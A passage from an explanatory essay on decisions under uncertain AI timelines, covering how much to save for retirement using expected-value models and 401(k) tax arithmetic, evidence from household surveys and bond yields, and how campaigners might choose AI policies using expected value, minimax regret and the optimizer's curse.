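| Catastrophe | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job loss without support | 0.15 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.675 |

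The weights add up to an expected value of 1.30 for saving the unit, so the person should save it. More than half of that value comes from job loss, which has a probability of only 15%. If that 15% is assigned to abundance instead, saving is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the person should spend the unit. If only part of it is moved to abundance, the break-even probability of job loss is about 8%. Much of the published advice on AI and retirement leaves out job loss and considers only a normal future, abundance and extinction.

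The economists' survey gives a rough idea of how likely job loss is. In its median forecasts, labour force participation in 2050 is about 4 percentage points lower after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, a difference of roughly 7% of workers. An average worker would therefore have about a 7% chance of losing work even if rapid progress were certain, and some of those who lost work would have public support. But someone who shares the economists' views also gives gradual change a much higher probability than 50%. If that probability is above about 83%, the ordinary reason for saving is enough by itself.

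The value of money in a world of abundance can also reverse the answer. With no chance of job loss, saving would break even when an extra unit of money is worth 0.1 after abundance arrives, instead of 0.01. Money might keep that much value if land or the newest medical treatments stayed scarce.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a stronger version of this possibility, in which AI takes over all human work and each household receives a share of AI's earnings that can depend on its wealth on the day AI arrives. If the shares are proportional to wealth, households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. If every household gets the same share, they save less than they otherwise would, and they run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca acknowledges that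 the 80% is extreme. The extra saving also gains households nothing in his model, since all of them save more and none gets ahead. But the comparison shows how much the decision to save depends on whether a person's wealth today will determine their income after AI arrives.

Four outcomes are still a simplification. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* lists futures that are neither normal nor doomed, including a pandemic that reshapes society, a war between major powers that slows AI research, and medicine that makes people much healthier. A war might wipe out savings, and better medicine might mean savings have to last many more years.

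### Ignoring scenarios that saving cannot affect

One person who works on detecting new pathogens expects AI to cause serious changes within two to five years. At work, they want a detection system running soon because AI makes it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, and they consider which parts of the job AI will speed up. At home, they still save for retirement and book dance performances a year ahead, and they used past electricity prices to judge the cost of solar panels. They defend this difference in an online post, arguing that a household's past choices will hardly matter if everyone ends up rich or dead, so it should plan for the world in which AI turns out to be no more transformative than the internet.

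The argument for ignoring a scenario is valid when all the options turn out equally well in it. Suppose a saver has decided how much to pay into a pension and is choosing between two funds. A catastrophe would make both worthless, so its probability doesn't affect which one to choose.

If a catastrophe happens, a person who spent a unit beforehand has still enjoyed it, while a person who saved it gets nothing. The possibility of catastrophe therefore matters when deciding whether to save, even though savings make no difference afterwards. In the version of the example without job loss, someone who considers only gradual change values saving at 1.2 and spending at 1, and so saves. Someone who includes all three outcomes values saving at only 0.64, and so spends.

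The pathogen worker's argument also leaves out job loss. Including a 15% chance of it raises the value of saving to 1.30, so the advice to save is right after all, though for a different reason. The two mistakes cancel with these numbers, but they wouldn't for someone who has a secure job and thinks catastrophe is likely.

Solar panels have the same problem as saving, because the household pays upfront and benefits over many years. The pathogen worker now thinks buying them may have been a mistake, because the money might have been more useful if they could still spend it. Treating work and home differently is still reasonable, because a pathogen detection system could save many lives if AI advances rapidly, while the household's savings may make almost no difference in that scenario.

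### How much to save

Each additional dollar a household saves is worth less than the one before, so the decision is usually how much to save. A simple rule from an online forum is to multiply the normal amount by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement. For someone who plans to retire in 2053, that probability is about 40% under Ord's forecast and less than 10% under Kokotajlo's, though Kokotajlo's uses a somewhat different threshold.

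The rule is close to what a standard model recommends. Let s be the share of income that a household saves, and suppose that the value of money is logarithmic, both now and in retirement. In a normal world the household maximises

ln(1 − s) + b × ln(s),

where b is the importance of retirement relative to working life. The best choice is s = b/(1 + b), so a household that normally saves 15% has a b of 0.176. If savings will matter only with probability P, then Pb replaces b:

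s = Pb/(1 + Pb).

With P = 0.5, the household should save 8.1% of its income, compared with 7.5% under the forum rule. The rule's proposer also suspected, from some early calculations, that the right amount was somewhat higher. The investment return doesn't appear in the formula because, with logarithmic values, a higher return makes each saved unit go further but also makes it less necessary.

Job loss changes the result more. If it has a probability of 15% and would require savings to last twice as many years as a normal retirement, that probability counts double, and P becomes 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.80. The household should then save 12.4%. If the chance of job loss is 25%, P is 1 and the household should save the full 15%, as if AI did not exist. The rule's proposer makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their job soon. Under this model, the exception seems to apply to anyone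 with a substantial chance of losing their job.

The rule also implies that young people should save the smallest fraction, since they have the longest wait until retirement. They can correct a mistake later, but only by saving more. If investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, someone who puts off saving for ten years must save 63% more to end up with the same amount.

### Saving normally, saving less and not saving

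In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) considers it very likely that AGI would be disastrous if it came reasonably soon, but still advises readers to save most of what they otherwise would. He argues partly that a normal future may happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one become anxious and find it hard to admit a mistake. He also thinks that spending more now stops being enjoyable within weeks or months. In the example, spending a unit would then be worth 1 only at first. Once the household has done what it most wanted to do, spending another unit might be worth 0.7, and saving would become the better choice at a much lower probability of job loss.

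Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets, because money can help a person influence events as well as retire, and in some futures starting with capital may be very important. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 adds little to what a person can spend if they intend to repay it, and they may have to repay it just when money would be most useful.

Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, were famous for not paying into their retirement accounts. He thinks they were perhaps not so crazy. The war they feared didn't happen, but that doesn't prove their estimate was wrong, since nobody would have been left to criticize them if it had.

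Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, has made the same choice as the RAND staff. He has not paid into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, for about ten years. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. That is well above the threshold in the example, where saving stops being worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe passes about 31%, if the probabilities of the other three outcomes shrink in proportion. He also says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", which removes the main reason to save. But if he had kept saving over the past decade, he could now spend that money on the campaign against superintelligence,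 which he considers urgent.

A smaller risk of catastrophe has little effect on the value of saving. In September 2026, the Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* asked whether such a risk is a reason not to invest in a pension. It put the odds that humans will still exist in 2030 at almost 90% and advised readers to make the most of it. Moving the example's 10% probability of catastrophe to gradual change raises the value of saving only from 1.30 to 1.42.

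### Taking the money out early

People who expect rapid change often worry that a retirement account will lock up their money until it is too late. In the United States, a saver who withdraws from a 401(k) before age 59½ usually pays income tax and a 10% penalty. Suppose a worker puts $100 of pay into investments that double. The worker's income tax rate is 24%, and the tax on investment gains is 15%.

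| Where the $100 of pay goes | Left after tax and penalties |
|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | $141 |
| 401(k), withdrawn in retirement | $152 |
| 401(k), withdrawn early while still earning | $132 |
| 401(k), withdrawn early after job loss, at a 12% tax rate | $156 |

The 401(k) gains $11 if the worker waits and loses $9 if they withdraw early while earning the same salary. It is therefore the better choice unless the chance of early withdrawal is above 57%. If the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, the worker has $198 even after the penalty.

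Mowshowitz thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty within a few years. At these rates, a worker who still has a salary would break even only after their investments grew eightfold, although yearly taxes on dividends in the ordinary account would bring that point forward. His conclusion is more plausible for someone who has lost their job, because without wages they would pay a lower rate of income tax. They would also need the money most then. American means tests for public help often exclude retirement accounts, and bankruptcy law protects much of the money in them.

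Someone who expects rapid change and large investment gains before age 59½ is probably better off with an ordinary account than a Roth account. In a Roth account, the saver pays income tax before contributing and can withdraw the gains tax-free after that age. Contributions are fairly easy to withdraw early, but a high earner who withdraws the gains early can lose 47% of them to tax and penalty, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary account.

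### Evidence from households

Economists expect people who fear losing their income to save more, which they call precautionary saving. The evidence on AI is mixed. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) examines the employed respondents in a US survey of about 1,300 household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save less of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% to 21%. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than similar workers without that worry to expect to save less.

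Many of them may have had no money to spare. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of other workers. Chapleau and colleagues also count investing separately from saving, so a worried worker planning to move money from a bank account into shares might appear to be saving less. And the survey asked about intentions, which people do not always carry out.

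In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found the opposite when they studied contributions to voluntary pension plans in Luxembourg. Workers who saw more risk from AI and other new technologies saved more, and the effect came mainly from people in less stable jobs. They used instrumental variables, a method for separating cause from correlation, to check that the fear led to the saving. Pension contributions are better evidence of behaviour than expectations about next year. But Luxembourg is rich, and American workers with the same fears may have less money left to save.

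### Evidence from interest rates

Interest rates might show what savers as a whole expect from AI. People who expect to be either very rich or dead have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives this as the standard prediction for both cases.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested how investors react to AI news by measuring US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moving to an earlier date. The changes around the other 13 were small enough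 to be chance.

With only 30 dates, other news could have produced some of the pattern, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with thousands of random sets. After adjusting for the many maturities they tested, they found that the result for all 30 releases was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. The result for the 17 encouraging releases was significant in both windows.

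In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI model release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if good news about AI progress did either, and several other explanations are possible. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors may see government debt as safer, and Andrews and Farboodi add that faster growth would improve the government's finances.

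In a later model by Maresca, workers who depend on wages and cannot buy risky assets save more when they expect AI to replace them, according to the financial newsletter Blockworks. Their demand for safe assets pushes interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the model's results, in which the safe rate falls to near zero, economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. In Maresca's earlier model, households compete for shares of AI's earnings, and one-year interest rates rise from 3% to between 10% and 16%. Both models assume that AI replaces human workers, so a low interest rate does not show that investors expect gradual change.

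In the later model, the form of saving can also matter as much as the amount. Suppose the person in the four-outcome example can buy only safe bonds, which return 1.2 in every outcome except catastrophe. Saving is then worth 0.63 instead of 1.30, so the person should spend the unit.

Shares in AI companies might do better, because they could rise just as AI takes the saver's job. Suppose they return 0.8 in gradual change, 20 in abundance and 6 in job loss. A unit invested in them is then worth 1.64. But if the 15% probability of job loss is moved to abundance, the unit is worth only 0.32, half as much as in the original investment, so the shares are a good buy only for someone who takes job loss seriously. They would also do badly in gradual change, when the saver would need an ordinary pension, which is a reason not to put everything into them. For people who fear a catastrophe, Mowshowitz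 adds the objection that buying shares in a company that is short of money helps it to build AI faster. He makes an exception for giants such as Google and Microsoft, whose spending hardly depends on their share price.

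## Choosing which AI policies to advocate

A law or treaty binds people who disagree with the forecast behind it, and officials may remember a false alarm for years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this dilemma in his newsletter in March 2025, in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025). He said he expected powerful AI soon, probably during the current US presidential term, but had so far advocated only measures that would help whenever it came.

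Clark listed four actions that he called "no regret" because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted outside organisations to measure and test AI systems, and governments to monitor the economy so that they notice the changes AI causes. He also wanted more investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. But he thought these actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

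The stronger measures he considered could all backfire if AI came late:

| Measure | Benefit if AI comes soon | Cost if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Less risk from hackers and disloyal staff | Miserable working conditions, slower progress, and companies that later give up on strict security |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | A check on imminent dangers | Delays, and a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
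| Loud public demonstrations of misuse | Officials pay attention | Officials ignore later warnings if the harm never comes |

A demonstration of misuse could also give someone the idea. Clark did not say which of these measures he would support.

A month later, in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training* (2025), he imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young expert announces that something like a god will arrive in two years. Every response has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry and raise tension between countries, and a new AI institute takes staff or money from other work. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more people and better information. A new law uses up political favours and attracts criticism for years. Campaigners will probably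 have to choose among these four policies.

### The case for resilience

The best-known argument against drastic measures is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI may eventually matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but that organisations will take decades to adopt it. They also think policymakers cannot simply compromise between this view and the fear of superintelligence, because some policies that reduce one risk increase another. Requiring licences to build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but would leave a few companies in control of the technology. Releasing models freely spreads power more widely, but could give anyone access to a system that cannot be controlled.

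Their answer is resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so filtering the recipient's email is the better defence. Similarly, laboratories can make biological attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call three kinds of resilience policy "no regret". The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skills through research, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third sets up direct defences, such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. More cautiously, they also recommend promoting competition and openly released models, which they admit would make a superintelligence harder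 to control. They tell policymakers to be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. A society that relied on nonproliferation would also be very vulnerable if someone leaked a model.

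In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan consider measures extraordinary if they act on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who are not causing it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though the scarcity of enriched uranium helps. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck in AI, where openly released models are only months behind the best. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later withdrew most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

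Resilience is hard to achieve because many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies must do their part. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at coordinating them, and that a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. A campaigner should therefore judge resilience by what governments are likely to carry out.

In July 2026 Narayanan restated the argument in a talk to AI researchers in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but does not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

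### The case for a negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement within about ten years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users of a technology determine its effects, while the slowest matter little. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting disease, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. AI companies, politicians and armed forces can also adopt AI without waiting for the rest of the economy.

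The reply's main policy argument is that uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI were safe. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess about COVID in early March 2020. Some people thought then that a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for, because nobody had proved that the virus would spread as well abroad as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing, and asks only that people weigh risks and benefits in the usual way.

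In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes "Plan A", a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5%. They would move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, then set a ceiling on AI ability and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Those AI systems, under heavy guard, would help researchers learn to make superintelligence safe.

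Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck conflicts with this plan, which treats chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous system will need fewer chips, so the bottleneck will weaken. Alexander accepts this and gives it as one reason to finish within a few decades. He also expects any treaty to fail eventually, and thinks a country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous system after a decade or more.

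The plan therefore calls for a limited slowdown. *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (Axios, 2026) reports that the aim is for development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who expects gradual change would consider this extraordinarily fast.

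Some proposals go further. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a longer halt, "Plan S", as a serious alternative. In the report's online discussion, one reader called for penalties for researchers who share new methods. One of its authors replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but that they might support such restrictions if someone could reduce that harm.

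### What each side would lose by being wrong

The two groups agree on more than their reputations suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and rules that keep AI from controlling critical systems. Both also think governments should watch for companies secretly automating their own research. Much of this overlaps with Clark's list and with the "no regret" resilience policies, so a campaigner can support it without deciding who is right about timelines.

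The joint essay also shows that a forecast can be wrong even when both groups agree on it. Both expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

The dispute is over how much further governments should go. If change is rapid and governments have relied on resilience, the AI Futures Project expects them to get only one chance to keep control. If they fail, the result could be extinction or permanent rule by a small group, and nobody could recall the powerful models that companies had released openly. If change is gradual and governments have adopted drastic measures, Narayanan and Kapoor expect those measures to reduce competition and research freedom, and to give governments powers that grow with each new technology.

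Alexander says little about the harm a slowdown would do if AI advances gradually. He writes that if AI will only produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would then delay those inventions and make the world worse for no reason. The commenter has a point, because inspections and controls on chips impose burdens even if AI never becomes dangerous. However, a limit on what AI can do causes little harm until AI reaches it. Limits that depend on AI's abilities are therefore safer to advocate than limits that take effect on a particular date.

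### Expected value and regret

Suppose a campaigner can put all their effort into one of three proposals. The drastic measure is a treaty that restricts AI development immediately. The routine measure helps businesses and public services to adopt AI. The robust option is a package of audits, incident reports and technical training for officials. A robust option does acceptably in every scenario considered, though it may be the best in none. These payoffs are invented:

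| | Rapid scenario | Gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 10 | −4 |
| Routine measure | 0 | 3 |
| Robust option | 4 | 2 |

If p is the probability of the rapid scenario, the expected values are:

drastic: 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

routine: 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

robust: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

The robust option overtakes the routine measure when 2 + 2p = 3 − 3p, which gives p = 0.2. The drastic measure overtakes the robust option when 14p − 4 = 2 + 2p, which gives p = 0.5. The robust option therefore has the highest expected value when p is between 0.2 and 0.5. At p = 0.3, its expected value is 2.6, compared with 2.1 for the routine measure and 0.2 for the drastic one.

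Another approach, the minimax regret rule, needs no probability. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that scenario. If change is rapid, the best payoff is 10 and the robust option's is 4, so its regret is 6. If change is gradual, the best payoff is 3 and the robust option's is 2, so its regret is 1.

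| | Regret, rapid | Regret, gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Routine measure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Robust option | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The rule picks the robust option, as expected value does for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5. Clark's "no regret" label is too generous by this definition, because a measure that helps in both scenarios can still leave a large regret if it helps too little in one. The 6 in the table corresponds to his worry that his list would not be enough.

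Minimax regret and expected value can lead to different choices. If the treaty were worth 12 in the rapid scenario instead of 10, the robust option's regret there would rise to 8, while the treaty's largest regret would stay at 7, so the treaty would become the minimax-regret choice. At a 0.3 probability of the rapid scenario, the robust option would still have the highest expected value, at 2.6 compared with 0.8 for the treaty.

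Minimax regret would choose the same option even if rapid change had a probability of only 1%, when the treaty's expected value would be about −3.8. Its choice can also change when someone proposes an option that nobody wants. Suppose the treaty's payoff is 10 again, and the options now include a permanent worldwide ban on AI worth 12 in the rapid scenario and −20 in the gradual one. The ban has a regret of 23 if change is gradual, but it raises the best payoff in the rapid scenario to 12. This raises the robust option's largest regret to 8 and leaves the treaty's at 7, so the rule switches from the robust option to the treaty, even though adding the ban changes neither option's payoffs.

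Regret is most useful for finding the scenario where an option fails badly. A campaigner with even a rough idea of the probabilities should use them to make the final choice.

### Preparing a drastic measure in advance

A government can prepare a drastic measure now and adopt it only if clear signs of rapid change appear. Plan A works somewhat like this, since in its scenario the US government proposes the treaty only after several alarming advances in AI. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in a crisis, and that the people who have a plausible plan ready get to shape it.

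The two camps roughly agree on what to watch for. Narayanan's framework assumes no break such as recursive self-improvement, and in a note to the Asterisk essay he and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. Clark now expects it soon, and predicted in his Oxford lecture *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026) that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by December 2028. He added that a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good if it were possible.

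Suppose the campaigner promotes the robust package and also helps to prepare a treaty, at a cost of 0.5 in the gradual scenario. If change is rapid, there is a 50% chance that governments recognise it in time and adopt the treaty, for a payoff of 10. Otherwise they have only the robust package, worth 4. The expected value is

p × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) + (1 − p) × 1.5 = 7p + 1.5(1 − p).

This is better than any of the three original options when p is between about 0.18 and 0.65. At p = 0.3, it is worth 3.15, compared with 2.6 for the robust package alone.

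The advantage depends on how well governments interpret the signs. At the same probability, preparation is worthwhile only if they have at least a 19% chance of acting in time. It also stops being worthwhile if they have more than about a 14% chance of adopting the treaty by mistake in the gradual scenario. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres is one or two years from being ready. If the decisive advances take only a year, governments that wait for them before starting to prepare will be too late.

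### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

Some critics of expected value object that a large enough payoff can outweigh almost any improbability. If the rapid scenario could end in extinction, someone might multiply its payoffs by 100, making the treaty worth 1,000 there and the robust option 400. The treaty then has the highest expected value whenever the probability of rapid change is above about 1%. If the stakes are infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of rapid change is enough to favor the treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to give absurd results.

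One reply is that drastic measures can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose that in the gradual scenario the treaty has a 1% chance of producing a lasting dictatorship, an outcome valued at −1,000. The probability of rapid change at which the treaty becomes the best choice then rises from 1% to 2.6%. With a 10% chance of dictatorship, this threshold rises to 15%. A calculation that includes the remote catastrophes a policy might prevent, but not those it might cause, will nearly always favour the policy.

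The survey forecasts for rapid AI progress also average 13 to 18%, which is far from tiny. One campaigner's chance of changing the outcome may be tiny, perhaps one in a million. The same is true of voting, and a million such campaigners could together make a real difference. The objection is stronger against someone who relies on a scenario with a probability of one in a billion and has no evidence for that figure. That person can reasonably cap how much any outcome counts, though philosophers disagree on where to set the cap.

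### No agreed probability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has similar cases or an exact model for advanced AI. Experts' estimates of the risk often differ by a factor of ten or more.

The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Governments still prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to address the danger that AI might damage social trust, although no one has an exact model of how that would happen.

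The campaigner often doesn't need an exact probability. In the original example, someone who thinks p is between 0.25 and 0.45 should choose the robust option. Only someone whose range crosses 0.2 or 0.5 has to narrow it or use another rule, such as minimax regret.

Campaigners assume probabilities even if they don't state them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend openly released models, with caution, despite the danger if superintelligence is close. If open release gains 4 in the gradual scenario and loses 6 in the rapid one, its expected value is positive only when the probability of rapid change is below 0.4. Anyone who supports open release at those payoffs is acting as if the probability is that low.

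Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy is harder to answer with arithmetic. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking that principle. A campaigner who agrees can exclude the treaty and use expected value to choose between the other two options, which have equal expected value at p = 0.2. The AI Futures Project responds that rules against discrimination by AI also rest on contested beliefs, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose those rules.

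### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is fair on average, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. If ten policies are all worth exactly 2, and the campaigner's estimates typically miss by 1 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average. The campaigner will choose that policy and be disappointed. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse when there are more options or the estimates are less certain.

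Drastic measures are especially likely to benefit from such errors, because there is little experience to base their estimates on. The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical policy, and to move uncertain estimates further. If the true values of policies and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

typical value + [V/(V + E)] × (estimate − typical value),

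where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the error.

Suppose the typical policy is worth 1 and V is 4. At p = 0.6, the original payoffs give the treaty an expected value of 4.4 and the robust option 3.2. If the estimate for the treaty typically misses by 4, E is 16 and the corrected value is 1 + 0.2 × 3.4 ≈ 1.7. If the estimate for the robust option typically misses by 1, its corrected value is 1 + 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 2.8, so the robust option is now better.

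Correcting estimates for past experience does not always favour caution, because it does not change the ranking of policies whose estimates are equally uncertain. The correction also depends on which past policies count as typical. Kapoor and Narayanan would point to the failed restrictions on encryption, while the AI Futures Project would point to problems that earlier governments left too long, such as antibiotic resistance. Someone whose estimate already allows for past experience should not correct it again.

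### What a warning costs

Campaigners can use their credibility now or save it for later. Jack Clark worried that people would see him as Chicken Little if he warned of particular dangers that did not appear. Listeners also have reason to be suspicious of warnings from AI companies. In *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, Willison says he tends to ignore bold claims from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence US policy, though he takes Clark more seriously than most.

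*AI 2027* shows both the benefit and the drawback of naming a year. Millions of people read it, including the US vice president. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a co-author explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and two co-authors had medians of 2031, but few readers noticed the difference. When Kokotajlo's forecast moved later again, before 2027 had begun, the press treated the change as a retreat. The reference list of the encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project* includes a *Guardian* headline from January 2026 about a leading expert who "delays timeline for possible destruction of humanity".

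Stating a probability can greatly reduce this cost. Suppose a listener gives even odds that an advocate is a reliable forecaster or an alarmist whose predictions come true only 2% of the time. The advocate predicts that AI will pass some threshold by the end of 2027. Bayes' rule gives the listener's trust afterwards:

| Stated chance | Trust if the year passes quietly | Trust if the prediction comes true |
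|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 98% |
| 25% | 43% | 93% |

An advocate who gives a 25% chance loses only 7 points of trust if nothing happens, and gains almost as much as the confident advocate if the prediction comes true. The advocate should state their real belief, though journalists may still leave the number out. Saying exactly what should happen by the date also helps. In an interview that Willison quotes, Clark expected very powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. People can argue about whether the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 meet that description when most jobs still look much as before. Clark's later prediction that AI would design its own successors is easier to check.

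Some warnings will damage trust even if they are right, because when officials act and prevent a disaster, the public sees no disaster, just as it would after a false alarm. Clark's imaginary policymaker is in this position after averting a catastrophe that most people never knew about. Advocates can prepare for this by saying beforehand which early signs they expect to see even if the policy succeeds.

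Withholding predictions also has drawbacks. If people inside AI companies expect enormous change but ask only for audits and more electricity, officials may reasonably conclude that the danger is modest. Clark thought people were right to look to him and the leading companies for answers, and that he should be more open about how hard the choices were. Advocates who make no predictions also can't earn trust by making accurate ones. Alexander trusts Kokotajlo partly because of his forecasts for 2021 to 2025, and credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026.

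Silence does harm mainly if change is rapid, and a mistaken warning does harm if change is gradual, so a campaigner can compare speaking and staying silent in the same way as the policies. Suppose that, compared with silence, confidently naming a year gains 5 if change is rapid and loses 2 if it is gradual, while giving an honest probability gains 4 if change is rapid and loses 0.5 if it is gradual. Giving the honest probability is better than silence when the probability of rapid change is above 11%. Confidently naming a year is the best choice only above 60%, when the campaigner's honest probability would already sound alarming.
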